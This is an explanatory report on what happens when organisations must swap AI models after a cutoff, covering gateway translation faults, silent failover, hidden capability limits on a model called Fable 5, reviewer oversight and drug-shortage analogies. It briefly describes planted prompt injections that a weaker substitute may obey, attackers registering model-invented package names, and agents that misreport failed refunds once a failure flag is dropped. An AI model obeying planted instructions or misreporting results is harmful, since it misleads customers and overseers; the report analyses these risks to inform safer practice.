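Earlier messages can contain limits as well as facts. Staff may have approved only $40 of the $400 the customer wanted, or the customer may have admitted that the parcel arrived. The shop's software may have added a warning that this account needs approval for every refund. A substitute that receives only "Yes, please go ahead" sees none of these messages. The stripped-down request in ContinuityBench also omitted the system prompt, so the substitute wouldn't see the shop's thirty-day rule. Pandey and Singh tested only the recall of facts, but a substitute also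 can't follow limits it hasn't received.

Forwarding the full history carries a smaller risk. If a customer planted an instruction earlier in the conversation and Claude ignored it, the text is still there, and a less resistant substitute model may act on it.

### What translation drops

Even when a gateway forwards everything, it has to convert the request from one provider's format to another's. Anthropic puts the system prompt in a separate field, for example, while OpenAI puts it at the start of the list of messages. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks these conversions by putting the original and translated requests into a common form and comparing them under 27 rules. The rules allow a role to be renamed but not a message to be dropped.

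Researchers sent 51 artificial requests in Anthropic's format along 14 routes through five open-source tools that translate requests into other formats. The tools openly rejected 29 of the 714 attempts and completed 685. In 127 of the completed attempts (18.5%), the tool silently changed or dropped information about prompts, roles or tools that the new format could have carried, and the result still passed the format checks. The requests were designed to combine many features, so 18.5% is not the rate in real traffic. The same problem occurred in 4 of 98 valid requests recorded from coding agents. In a separate test, the checker used to detect these changes found 95 of 125 planted faults and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 acceptable changes.

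One experiment tested a restriction added partway through a conversation. After an agent had listed some files, a system instruction disabled its command tool and told it to refuse any further use. The user then asked the agent to delete a file. Of the six tool versions tested, two rejected the request with an error and two passed the instruction on intact. LiteLLM turned the instruction into a user message, and the tool @musistudio/llms deleted the instruction without warning. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused to use the command tool under all 11 wordings when the instruction was intact, and under none when it was deleted. Turning the instruction into a user message did less harm than deleting it, as some refusals remained in five of the six combinations of model and position.

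Translating between providers' formats can also make an agent less honest about results. Anthropic's format has a flag for a failed tool call, and several translation tools drop it when converting requests for Gemini, even though Gemini's format has a place for it. Over ten scenarios, two Gemini models handled the failure as the test required in 30 of 30 runs with the flag and in none without it. A refund agent that never received the flag could promise a customer money after the payment had failed. The effect depends on the prompt, since in another test Gemini 3.8 Flash handled the failure every time without the flag.

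A routine quality check could miss all of this. On 100 school maths problems, translated requests caused no detectable drop in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy.

Liu and colleagues found more serious behaviour in complete gateways. CLIProxyAPI switched off Gemini's safety filters without logging the change, so an organisation that relied on them would have had no record of the loss. When a request for a Claude model failed, another gateway, Bifrost, sent it to a different provider and returned the answer in Anthropic's format with the code 200, which means success. The change of provider appeared only in the response headers, which an application may never read. Bifrost also forwarded the client's authentication headers, which can contain secret keys, to the second provider.

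Bifrost also switched providers after a 400 error, which a provider returns when it considers a request invalid, so the switch didn't require an outage. It was the only one of five surveyed gateways reported to switch this way by default, and the fallback tests used simulated providers. Portkey instead rejected every Anthropic-format request bound for OpenAI or Gemini. That is safer than silently losing a limit, but a company that discovered it during a cutoff would have no working agent.

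Liu and colleagues publicly reported 26 issues in October 2026. By 15 October, at most about two weeks later, maintainers had fixed seven, partly fixed one and closed one without a reply, while 17 remained open. Liu and colleagues had first disclosed the safety-sensitive findings privately, but this had not led to any separate fix by 15 October.

### Backups with the same faults

A backup model can receive a request intact and still give the same wrong answer as the first model. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) studied models that invent names of software packages when they write code. An attacker who registers an invented name can put malicious software on the computer of anyone who follows the model's suggestion. The system in the study asked Llama 3.1 8B for code, checked each package name and tried once more if a name looked false. If the second attempt failed, it passed the job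 to the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

The smaller model failed on 86 of 300 requests. A rate limit blocked one of these from reaching the larger model, which succeeded on only 14 of the other 85. Both models' answers included invented names such as "vectorcache" and "embedflow". Raj and Sahu recommend a backup from another model family, but they didn't have the budget to test one, so their study doesn't show how much it would help.

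The 71 repeated failures probably exaggerate what the two models have in common. The larger model was given only requests that the smaller one had already failed, and many were designed to cause errors. Of the eight recurring names that Raj and Sahu list, three ("pdfgenius", "ultrarag" and "hyperfaiss") appeared in the test prompts. The checker also raised false alarms. It flagged "pil" 36 times, a fifth of all its flags, although programmers import the genuine package Pillow under that name, so any competent model would write the same line and fail the check.

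A backup from the same family as the old model is more likely to refuse similar requests, but also to have similar faults. A model from another family should share fewer of those faults, though Elliot Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors suggests that it will still share many.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

A provider can also change what a customer gets while the first model is working normally. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models without telling users when it did so.

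In the hidden version, Anthropic would make Fable 5's own answers less effective rather than fall back to a different model, according to the original wording quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). It would do this by methods such as altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push a model's activations in a chosen direction) or applying a small amount of extra training. Secondary accounts were less precise. For example, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) says the model would quietly downgrade its responses, which could be taken to mean that a weaker model answered. The limits covered work such as building systems for large-scale training and designing AI chips, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

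A customer who checked the model's name would not have noticed the change, because Fable 5 was still answering. This was closer to an unannounced version change than to failover.

Researchers objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict such work but called the initial version a serious mistake.

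*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement on why it made the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

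Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. In its apps, these requests now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. In customers' own software, the response includes the reason for a refusal or indicates that a fallback happened. A spokesperson told Goldman that with the change, users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

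### Telling users which model answered

The main argument for disclosure is that how people check an answer depends on what they believe about its source. A researcher who tested Fable 5's skill at building training systems under the hidden limits would have mistaken the effect of the limits for a lack of skill in the model. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about benchmarks that reach models through translation software. If the shop knows that its backup model has taken over, it can hold large refunds for approval and later trace a bad refund to the model that approved it. Disclosure also matters if the shop has promised its customers that their messages will go only to certain companies.

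Anthropic's point about probing is the best argument against disclosing fallbacks. Someone who sees every fallback can adjust a request until it gets through. Attackers can also use a notice that a backup is running to time their attempts, since the backup may resist planted instructions less well. Most shoppers couldn't do much with the knowledge that Gemini had answered them, and people soon ignore a notice that appears often.

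These objections apply mainly to telling the public. The organisation that runs the service should always learn which model answered and whether the provider altered it, because it chose and tested a particular model and is responsible for the result. A provider can disclose this without explaining exactly what triggered a safeguard. The public needs to know about a switch if it changes what people should do. Diplomats using StateChat, for example, needed to know that the new model's training data were older.

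The information also has to reach someone who will use it. Bifrost disclosed the new provider, but in a header that a shop's software might discard. The shop would need the model's name in its own records, beside the refund the model approved.

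## Human oversight after a switch

The online shop's last layer of protection is the staff who check the refund agent's work. They stay on after a cutoff, but part of their skill is specific to the old model. They can't read every decision, so they have learned from experience which ones to check. If the old model often approved late returns, they check those and skip decisions about wrong sizes. When another model takes over, they keep looking for the old model's mistakes, although the new model makes different ones.

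Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon employee, studies automation bias, people's tendency to leave too much to machines, at Georgetown University. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she worried that removing Claude would bring "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias" in the early stages, because people would check for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. According to the article, the most exposed staff would be the heaviest users, who had built the most customised ways of working. Kahn said the Pentagon used Claude much like a chatbot on top of existing software and it couldn't trigger a weapon, so the likeliest harm was that an analyst would believe a faulty summary. Nobody has published a measurement that tests her expectation, which dates from the start of the transition.

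### What reviewers catch before and after

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 50 wrong. Late returns account for 200 of the decisions and 40 of the mistakes. Staff check every late return and nothing else, and they recognise every mistake they see. The substitute's mistakes are spread evenly over all 1,000 decisions.

| | Old model | Substitute with as many mistakes | Substitute with half as many |
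|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the 200 decisions staff check | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Mistakes in the other 800 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Share of mistakes caught | 80% | 20% | 20% |

If the substitute makes as many mistakes as the old model, four times as many now reach customers. Even with half as many mistakes, twice as many reach customers as before. The substitute would have to make about a quarter as many mistakes as the old model to keep the number reaching customers at ten a week. The staff's records would also be misleading, because they would show ten mistakes a week instead of 40, which looks like a great improvement.

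The even spread is an assumption that seems more realistic for some tasks than for others. Sheng and Lu checked whether the old model had been unsure about the answers that became wrong after an update. They compared pairs of questions the old model had answered correctly, one of which the new model got wrong. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, the old model had been less confident about the newly wrong one in 74% to 84% of pairs, depending on the update, compared with 50% expected by chance. On two sets of programming tasks, the figure was between 44% and 70%. Reviewers who concentrate on a model's least confident answers might therefore keep some of their advantage on simple questions but much less on code. The programming sets were small, and every update stayed within one model family.

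### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this effect with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict or compute the answer, which was always right but earned nothing. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

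Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed. Its mistakes followed a pattern they could see. For example, it might fail on objects that were both blue and square. Workers couldn't learn to sort the objects themselves, because the correct labels were random.

After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, its pattern of mistakes stayed the same. For a second group, the pattern narrowed, for example to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new kinds of mistake, and the workers' scores improved. For a third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Although their Marvin was now more accurate, these workers did worse than those whose Marvin had not changed at all. Scores settled again once people had learned the new pattern.

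An extreme case shows how this can happen. Before Marvin improves, a worker who knows its error pattern perfectly computes 20 objects in every hundred, accepts the other 80 and earns $3.20. Suppose the improved Marvin's 15 mistakes all fall among those 80. If the worker still follows the old pattern, they earn 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. A newcomer who accepts everything earns 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents, so in this case the worker with outdated knowledge earns less than the one with none.

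Workers in the game learned immediately whether each decision was right. A shop may learn about a wrong refund weeks later or never, so its staff would probably take longer to adjust. But language models rarely fail in patterns as simple as the game's blue squares. Real reviewers probably know their model less well than these workers knew Marvin, so they have less knowledge to lose in a switch.

### The compatibility score

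Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

A score of 1 means that the updated program is still right on every case the old one got right. To see what scores ordinary training produces, the researchers trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. One program predicted which patients would die in hospital. The extra data raised its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was 0.40, meaning that the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Across three prediction tasks and two types of program, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

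Compatibility is one minus the negative-flip rate, when that rate counts only cases the old model got right. In Sheng and Lu's multiple-choice results, newer language models lost 25% to 29% of the old correct answers, so their compatibility was 0.71 to 0.75. *MUSCLE* (2024), another study of language-model updates, found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. This is a bad sign for cutoffs, because a substitute chosen in a hurry may be no better than the model it replaces.

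Oversight can fail even when the compatibility score is high. The shop's first substitute gets right about 95% of the decisions that the old model got right, for a score of 0.95, yet the mistakes that reach customers rise from 10 to 40. The score counts every new mistake equally, whether or not anyone checks that kind of decision. Bansal and colleagues also define a "locally compatible" update, which introduces no new mistakes in the cases where a particular user trusts the AI. For the shop, those cases are the 800 decisions that nobody opens.

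Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty during training for each mistake on a case the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues found that this often reduced accuracy only slightly at first, but that high compatibility reduced it more. The method is little use after a cutoff, because the organization that lost access didn't train the substitute, and the company that did wasn't trying to match a competitor's model.

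### Whether people become more careful

A visible switch might plausibly make people more alert instead, but the available evidence gives this little support. Staff grow complacent with a familiar tool, and learning that an unknown model has replaced it could prompt them to check its output more.

No published experiment appears to have repeated Bansal and colleagues' test with language models. The closest later study, *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), used face recognition. Its 252 participants tried to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs from a list of similar faces. Each person did eight searches, and the software chose at random between a 2017 model and a 2021 model. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

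Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there was one and in 62% of the cases where there was none, even though the models differed greatly. The old model returned an average of 378 faces per search and the new one 20. Participants who believed that the model had switched scrolled through about two more results, but they made no more comparisons and took no more time. The new model found 76% of the correct matches on its own, compared with 54% for the old one, but participants' rate rose only from 56% to 63%.

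Those participants had to guess whether a switch had happened, so the experiment doesn't show what an announcement would do. In a second, much smaller study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification site about the new model and let them compare it with the old one. The users paid attention, but they formed conflicting theories about how the models worked. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. An announcement may therefore make people curious without teaching them where the new model fails.

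Warning people that the new version might be worse doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a simple game-playing agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. The software then offered an updated agent, and the researchers told participants that updates could help or harm. When the update had made the agent worse overall, participants who watched both agents play the board they had just given corrections on chose the better, older agent only 42.0% of the time. Those who watched a board where the two agents' scores differed most chose it 72.7% of the time. People who have just corrected an agent have a special reason to expect improvement, so staff given an unwanted substitute may be more suspicious. But after a cutoff, staff couldn't make the more useful comparison because they would no longer have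 the old agent.

Research on language models gives less direct evidence about what people learn and how quickly they revise it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined posts by people who objected when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. They described learning the model's quirks and building their work around its outputs, and felt that its removal had wasted that effort. These were the most attached users, so they don't represent everyone. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people form one overall impression of an AI and carry it from task to task. Reviewers who first see a substitute handle easy refunds well could therefore trust it too much on hard ones. However, *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) found that regular users changed how they thought of a model over time and between tasks,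 so some reviewers' habits may be easier to unlearn.

Even alert staff need time to review decisions. If mistakes are spread evenly, the shop's reviewers would have to check 800 decisions a week instead of 200 to catch 80% of them, just when the cutoff has given everyone else extra work.

### Unapproved workarounds

Reviewers can check only the work they receive, and after a cutoff some staff may regain access to an AI model on their own. The best evidence of how quickly this happens comes from Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT.

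In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones and tracked two ways around Italy's ChatGPT ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country, and Tor hides where a connection comes from. On the first working day after the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by about 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over that week, about 9% more people used Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block.

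The paper's best-known result was that programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. That figure counted only software releases, which are rare, by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers and finds no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's faulty code. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. *Beyond Code* used a different measure and found that productivity fell by 8.7% just after the ban.

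The studies disagree about output, but all three report a jump in interest in evading the ban. They measured that interest across the whole Italian population, so they can't show how many programmers evaded the ban for work. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their equipment, and infer that people probably used these tools mainly on private devices and home networks.

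A VPN restores access only if the model is still running for somebody else, so it would have been useless when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone. When an employer bans a provider that still serves the public, as US agencies did with Claude, an employee needs only a personal account to get around the ban. The Pentagon official who worked much faster at home with a personal Claude subscription shows how strong the temptation can be.

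Many workers already have such accounts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) collects surveys on "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, 70% of employees who used AI for work used free public tools, while 42% used tools their employer provided. In the same survey, 44% admitted breaking their organisation's rules on AI and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and partially sighted software professionals, some of whose employers had banned generative AI. Three said they used it anyway on a personal laptop, partly because they feared being slower without it. These sources describe ordinary working life, and no 2026 study appears to have measured whether such use rises after a cutoff.

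Suppose a shop employee pastes a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot and asks whether to give a refund. The chatbot still has its provider's safeguards, but not the shop's thirty-day rule, guardrails or approval step. The customer's details have also gone to a company the shop may have no contract with. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which studies critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, warns that personal accounts make AI use harder for an organisation to see and audit. The shop's records would show the refund as the employee's own decision, so the staff who check the agent's work would never see it.

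## What forced substitution did in medicine and software

Medicine has better records than the AI industry of what happens when a product becomes unavailable and people must use their second choice. Hospitals record which drugs each patient received and whether the patient died, and safety organisations collect reports of errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was tracking 61 drug shortages in 2005 and more than 250 by 2011, according to Cierniak, Gaunt and Grissinger (2019), in *Drug Shortages*.

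### The norepinephrine shortage of 2011

Norepinephrine is the first-choice drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure collapse. Supplies ran short across the United States in 2011. In a 2017 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Emily Vail and colleagues studied the effects using the records of 27,835 adults with septic shock at 26 hospitals between July 2008 and June 2013. All the hospitals normally gave norepinephrine to at least 60% of such patients, and all ran short at some point in 2011. The researchers counted a hospital as short in any quarter of that year when its use of the drug fell more than 20% below its usual level.

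| | Normal quarters | Shortage quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 25,874 | 1,961 |
| Deaths in hospital | 9,283 | 777 |
| Death rate | 35.9% | 39.6% |

At the normal death rate of 35.9%, about 704 of the 1,961 patients would have died, 73 fewer than actually did. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 1.15 times as high during a shortage (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.30). That would raise the death rate to 39.2%, but the data are consistent with anything from 36.1%, barely above normal, to 42.1%.

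At the worst point, the share of patients receiving norepinephrine fell from 77% to 56%, while the share receiving phenylephrine, the usual substitute, rose from 36% to 54%. Some patients received both. According to Fox News, Hannah Wunsch, one of the researchers, said that guidelines suggested dopamine instead, but that doctors may have preferred phenylephrine because it isn't linked to a rapid heartbeat. Nobody had studied phenylephrine as a replacement for norepinephrine in septic shock.

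Both drugs raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Norepinephrine also stimulates the heart a little, whereas phenylephrine does not and can reduce the amount of blood the heart pumps. A patient on phenylephrine could therefore have equally good blood pressure while less blood reached the kidneys. The study did not measure blood flow, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is right, relying on blood pressure to judge the substitute drug was like judging a substitute AI model by how fluently it answers.

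Vail and colleagues couldn't randomly assign patients to a shortage, so they couldn't be sure that the shortage caused the extra deaths. Comparing the same hospitals at different times removes much of the effect of lasting differences between them, such as better staffing, but not the effect of other changes in the same months, such as a bad flu season. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers didn't find that deaths rose most where norepinephrine use fell most, which would have strengthened the case for harm. They suggested that too few hospitals had extreme shortages to reveal such a pattern. The study also left out patients who died on the first day of treatment, so it would miss some of the harm if the shortage delayed treatment.

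The size of the difference suggests that the change of drug was not the whole cause. Suppose norepinephrine use fell by 30 percentage points in a shortage quarter, and only the patients who went without it were harmed. All 3.7 extra deaths per hundred patients would then be among those 30, raising their risk of dying by about 12 percentage points. That is a large effect for a swap between drugs that have mostly shown no clear difference in randomised trials. Late treatment, doctors' uncertainty about how to dose the substitute, or some unrelated change could also have contributed to the deaths.

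### Morphine doses of a stronger drug

Errors during painkiller shortages have a clearer cause. Hydromorphone does the same job as morphine but is about 7.5 times as potent when injected into a vein, although estimates range from 4 to 8 times, according to *Adverse Drug Events with HYDROmorphone* (2010). The Hospitalist's *Patient Safety and Communication Errors* reports that two patients died when morphine was scarce and staff gave them hydromorphone at morphine doses.

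The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that collects reports of medication errors, describes a similar case in *Short of Everything Except Errors* (2012). A doctor prescribed 2 mg of hydromorphone, equivalent to about 14 mg of morphine, for a patient who wasn't used to opioids. A pharmacist approved the dose and a nurse injected it. The patient needed an antidote and monitoring in a critical care unit.

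Three professionals let the dose through, probably because 2 mg is an ordinary amount of morphine. Emergency staff at one hospital hesitated to give 7 to 10 mg of morphine but readily gave 1 to 1.5 mg of hydromorphone, which is about as strong. The smaller number may have made the dose seem milder. Written guidance was also unreliable. Hydromorphone's label listed a starting dose of 1 to 2 mg for patients new to opioids, while another reference work recommended 0.2 to 0.6 mg.

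Other errors came from following a familiar procedure with a different product. Cierniak and colleagues describe a hospital pharmacy that had been diluting the painkiller nalbuphine to half its strength because only a concentrated version was available. When a weaker version arrived, staff diluted it too, so for a couple of weeks patients probably received half the dose on the label. A system prompt written for an organisation's old model can become wrong in the same way when the model changes.

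Informal habits failed in the same way. Some anaesthetists checked whether a syringe of the sedative midazolam was new by whether it held 5 millilitres. During a shortage, the pharmacy sometimes supplied 2-millilitre vials, so a new syringe could hold less. ISMP reports that somebody mistook the last 2 millilitres in a used syringe for a new dose and gave it to a second patient. No written instruction mentioned the habit, so nobody updating the hospital's procedures would have known to change it.

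The return of the usual product can cause errors too. One nurse had become used to 20 mg vials of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, while the 40 mg vials were scarce. When the 40 mg vials came back, the nurse gave two of them for a 40 mg order, twice the intended dose. The patient was not harmed.

Beverly Philip, a professor of anaesthesiology at Harvard, told KFF Health News that hospitals make their systems safe for the drugs and processes they ordinarily use. Once those change, Philip said, "the safety that we had built in is just not there anymore".

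Surveys suggest that such errors are common, but they can't give a rate, because people who have seen an error are more likely to respond and several of them may describe the same event. In a 2010 ISMP survey of more than 1,800 health workers, one in four reported that a shortage had led to an error that reached a patient, and one in five reported a bad outcome (Bell 2011, *Managing Drug Shortages*). In a 2017 survey of nearly 300 people, mostly hospital pharmacy staff, 21% knew of at least one such error in the previous six months. They described close to 100 errors, 67% of which involved a wrong dose or concentration (ISMP, *Drug Shortages Continue to Compromise Patient Care*).

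In ISMP's smaller 2012 survey, harm most often occurred because the substitute didn't treat the patient well enough, which happened in 35% of the harmful cases. Staff made an error with the substitute in 27%, and in another 27% the patient went without an important drug. Better instructions could have prevented many of the errors, but they wouldn't have made the substitutes more effective.

### Contaminated heparin

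Heparin prevents blood clots, and manufacturers make it from pig intestines. In 2007, when more than half of the world's supply came from Chinese raw material, disease swept through China's pig herds. The price more than doubled between May and November, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012). In November, dialysis patients in the United States began to have severe allergic reactions. Somebody had diluted the heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a synthetic substance that cost nearly 100 times less to produce.

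Standard tests missed the contaminant in heparin because they measured how well a sample slowed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that testers had assumed contamination would make heparin weaker. The contaminant also slowed clotting, so the samples passed. A reseller of scarce access to a frontier model could do something similar by passing requests to a cheaper model that handles the customer's usual test questions.

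The contamination was almost certainly deliberate. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* traced it to the first steps of production and concluded it was intentional, and FDA officials believe the motive was money. The link to the pig shortage is less certain. Chinese exports of heparin grew while the price was doubling, according to Pharmaceutical Executive, which is odd if pigs were scarce and the product was pure. But the contaminant was so cheap that dilution would have been profitable in a normal year too. Members of Congress later cited evidence of material from other animals in Chinese heparin before the 2008 crisis, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The shortage probably made adulteration more tempting, but investigators never found the culprits, so their motive is unconfirmed.

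The number of deaths is also uncertain. *Staff Testimony* (2008), from the congressional Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, associates at least 81 deaths with the contaminated drug, and a later review puts the worldwide total at nearly 150. But *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the FDA could not firmly connect any death to a contaminated batch. Many of the patients were already very ill, and only 13 of the 94 death reports gave a batch number. An organisation that doesn't record which model produced each answer would have the same trouble tracing harm to a substitute model.

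Fear of another shortage delayed the response. Baxter and APP each supplied about half of the heparin in the United States. Baxter recalled nine batches on 17 January 2008. In early February, the FDA worked to postpone a wider recall until it knew whether APP could supply the whole country. Baxter recalled the rest of its heparin vials on 29 February, so suspect products stayed on sale for about three more weeks.

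### Kaspersky and Huawei

In June 2024 the US government banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, on national security grounds. New sales had to end on 20 July and updates on 29 September. Antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new threats, so existing customers had about three months to find a replacement.

Kaspersky arranged for UltraAV, a little-known program from the American company Pango, to take over its customers' protection, and emailed them about the change in early September. Later that month, many Windows users found that Kaspersky's program had removed itself and installed UltraAV. The emails hadn't made clear that this would happen automatically, and some users thought their computers had a virus. As with silent failover between AI models, people were relying on a product they hadn't chosen and in some cases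 had never heard of.

Kaspersky said it wanted to avoid a gap in protection, which is a reasonable aim. Many people ignore emails about software, so without the automatic switch some would have kept an antivirus program that no longer received updates. Kaspersky could have kept most of that benefit while giving customers clear notice and a chance to decline. No published study appears to have compared infection rates on customers' computers before and after the switch, so nobody knows whether UltraAV protected them as well.

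In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying the Chinese phone maker Huawei, and Google stopped providing its apps and services for new Huawei models. Temporary licences let Google keep supporting existing phones until August 2020, so people who already owned a Huawei phone kept Google's app store. Buyers of later models, such as the Mate 30, had to use Huawei's own store.

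Huawei phones generally kept receiving security updates, although many owners had feared they would not. Android's core is open-source software, so Huawei could still include Google's published fixes in its own updates. However, the new phones lacked Google's certification and Play Protect, its service for detecting harmful apps. Some owners installed Google's apps from unofficial sources, and Google warned in February 2020 that such copies might have been altered. Losing Play Protect resembles losing an AI provider's classifiers, because in both cases the product still works normally. There appear to be no public figures on whether Huawei owners encountered more harmful apps as a result.

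### How far the comparison holds

The medical errors are a better guide to how AI substitutions fail than to how often they will. Shire and Kim's guardrail probes failed much as the nalbuphine dilution did, because their threshold was right only for the earlier model. But a 3.7-point rise in deaths from septic shock is no basis for estimating how many bad refunds a substitute model will approve.

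A drug's strength is also far more stable than a model's behavior. A pharmacist can convert morphine doses to hydromorphone with a chart that is roughly right for most patients. Nobody can make such a chart for two models, because the difference between them can vary with the task and the attacker, and a provider can change either model without renaming it.

Deaths are easier to count than most of the harm a model does. A shop may never learn that its agent revealed a customer's address, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a refusal was justified. Serious failures may also be too rare for a small test to detect. Suppose planted instructions succeed 0.5% of the time against one model and 1% against another. A tester would need about 4,700 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

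But the shop has an advantage over a hospital. It could run 4,700 attempts on several models within days, giving each model the same cases. A hospital can't treat the same patient twice, so Vail and colleagues needed five years of records and still couldn't settle the cause. Evidence about AI cutoffs is therefore lacking partly because nobody has run or published the tests.

The norepinephrine and morphine shortages may understate the danger of deliberate exploitation. Nobody was trying to make phenylephrine fail, but people who want free refunds will look for weaknesses in the shop's new model and share what they find. The heparin case is closer, because somebody exploited a gap in the tests. Several professionals also usually handle a drug before it reaches a patient. Their checks failed in the hydromorphone case, but an agent that pays refunds automatically may have no such checks.

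Organisations can often reverse a change of software faster than doctors can reverse a drug's effects. When Fable 5 came back, a customer could return to it by changing a model name. But switching back is possible only if the old model returns, and it doesn't recover money already paid out or make a leaked address private again. Switching back can also cause new errors, as it did with the furosemide vials. For example, a shop that loosened its prompt because the substitute refused too many refunds would have to remember to tighten it again.

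## Preparing for a cutoff and keeping the power to withdraw a model

An organisation has to prepare for a cutoff while its old model still works, because afterwards it has nothing to compare a substitute with. Consultancies and law firms gave plenty of advice after the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But no published study appears to have followed prepared and unprepared organisations through a cutoff, so the evidence for each measure comes from model retirements, experiments and reports from a few companies.

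### Six preparations

The easiest preparation is to list every service that depends on a model, including services bought from other companies. US agencies lacked such a list in 2026 and had to search their systems for Claude after the president banned it. Forrester advises customers to ask software suppliers which AI models each product uses and whether the supplier has tested its own fallback. Greenberg Traurig suggests also checking aliases and routing rules, because a tool that automatically switches to a provider's newest model may be using one that nobody chose.

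An inventory mostly takes staff time, and it goes out of date unless somebody maintains it. Software can do part of the work. Kim proposes an automatic check that compares the model names in a program's code with providers' retirement lists and raises an error before the shutdown date. The check shows where the names are, though it can't predict a cutoff. In 26% of the migrations Kim studied, programmers had to change the name in three or more files, and someone in a hurry could easily miss one.

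An organisation also needs permission to use a replacement model, which is why the State Department's chatbot fell back on the older GPT-4.1. Approving a second model in advance avoids this problem but requires a legal and security review. According to Greenberg Traurig, that review may have to cover matters such as promises to customers, restrictions on data handling and industry rules.

Approval alone doesn't make a model a usable backup. At Verint, a customer-service software company, eleven models had passed internal review, but only five of them passed testing. Of those five, only Qwen3-32B was available in all four overseas regions that Casey and colleagues list, and it couldn't process files.

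The organisation should run its safety regression tests on both models and save the result of every case. After it loses the old model, it can then still find negative flips, which are cases the old model passed and the new one fails. The main work is human grading. Verint's staff graded 146 answers by hand to measure how often the AI judge was wrong, but they can reuse those grades whenever they test another model. Verint had to drop one public test set because it produced too few wrong answers to check the judge against. A safety test has the same weakness if the old model passes almost everything, so the online shop should keep every real failure it finds. Tests like these catch faults, but nobody has shown how much harm they prevent after a cutoff.

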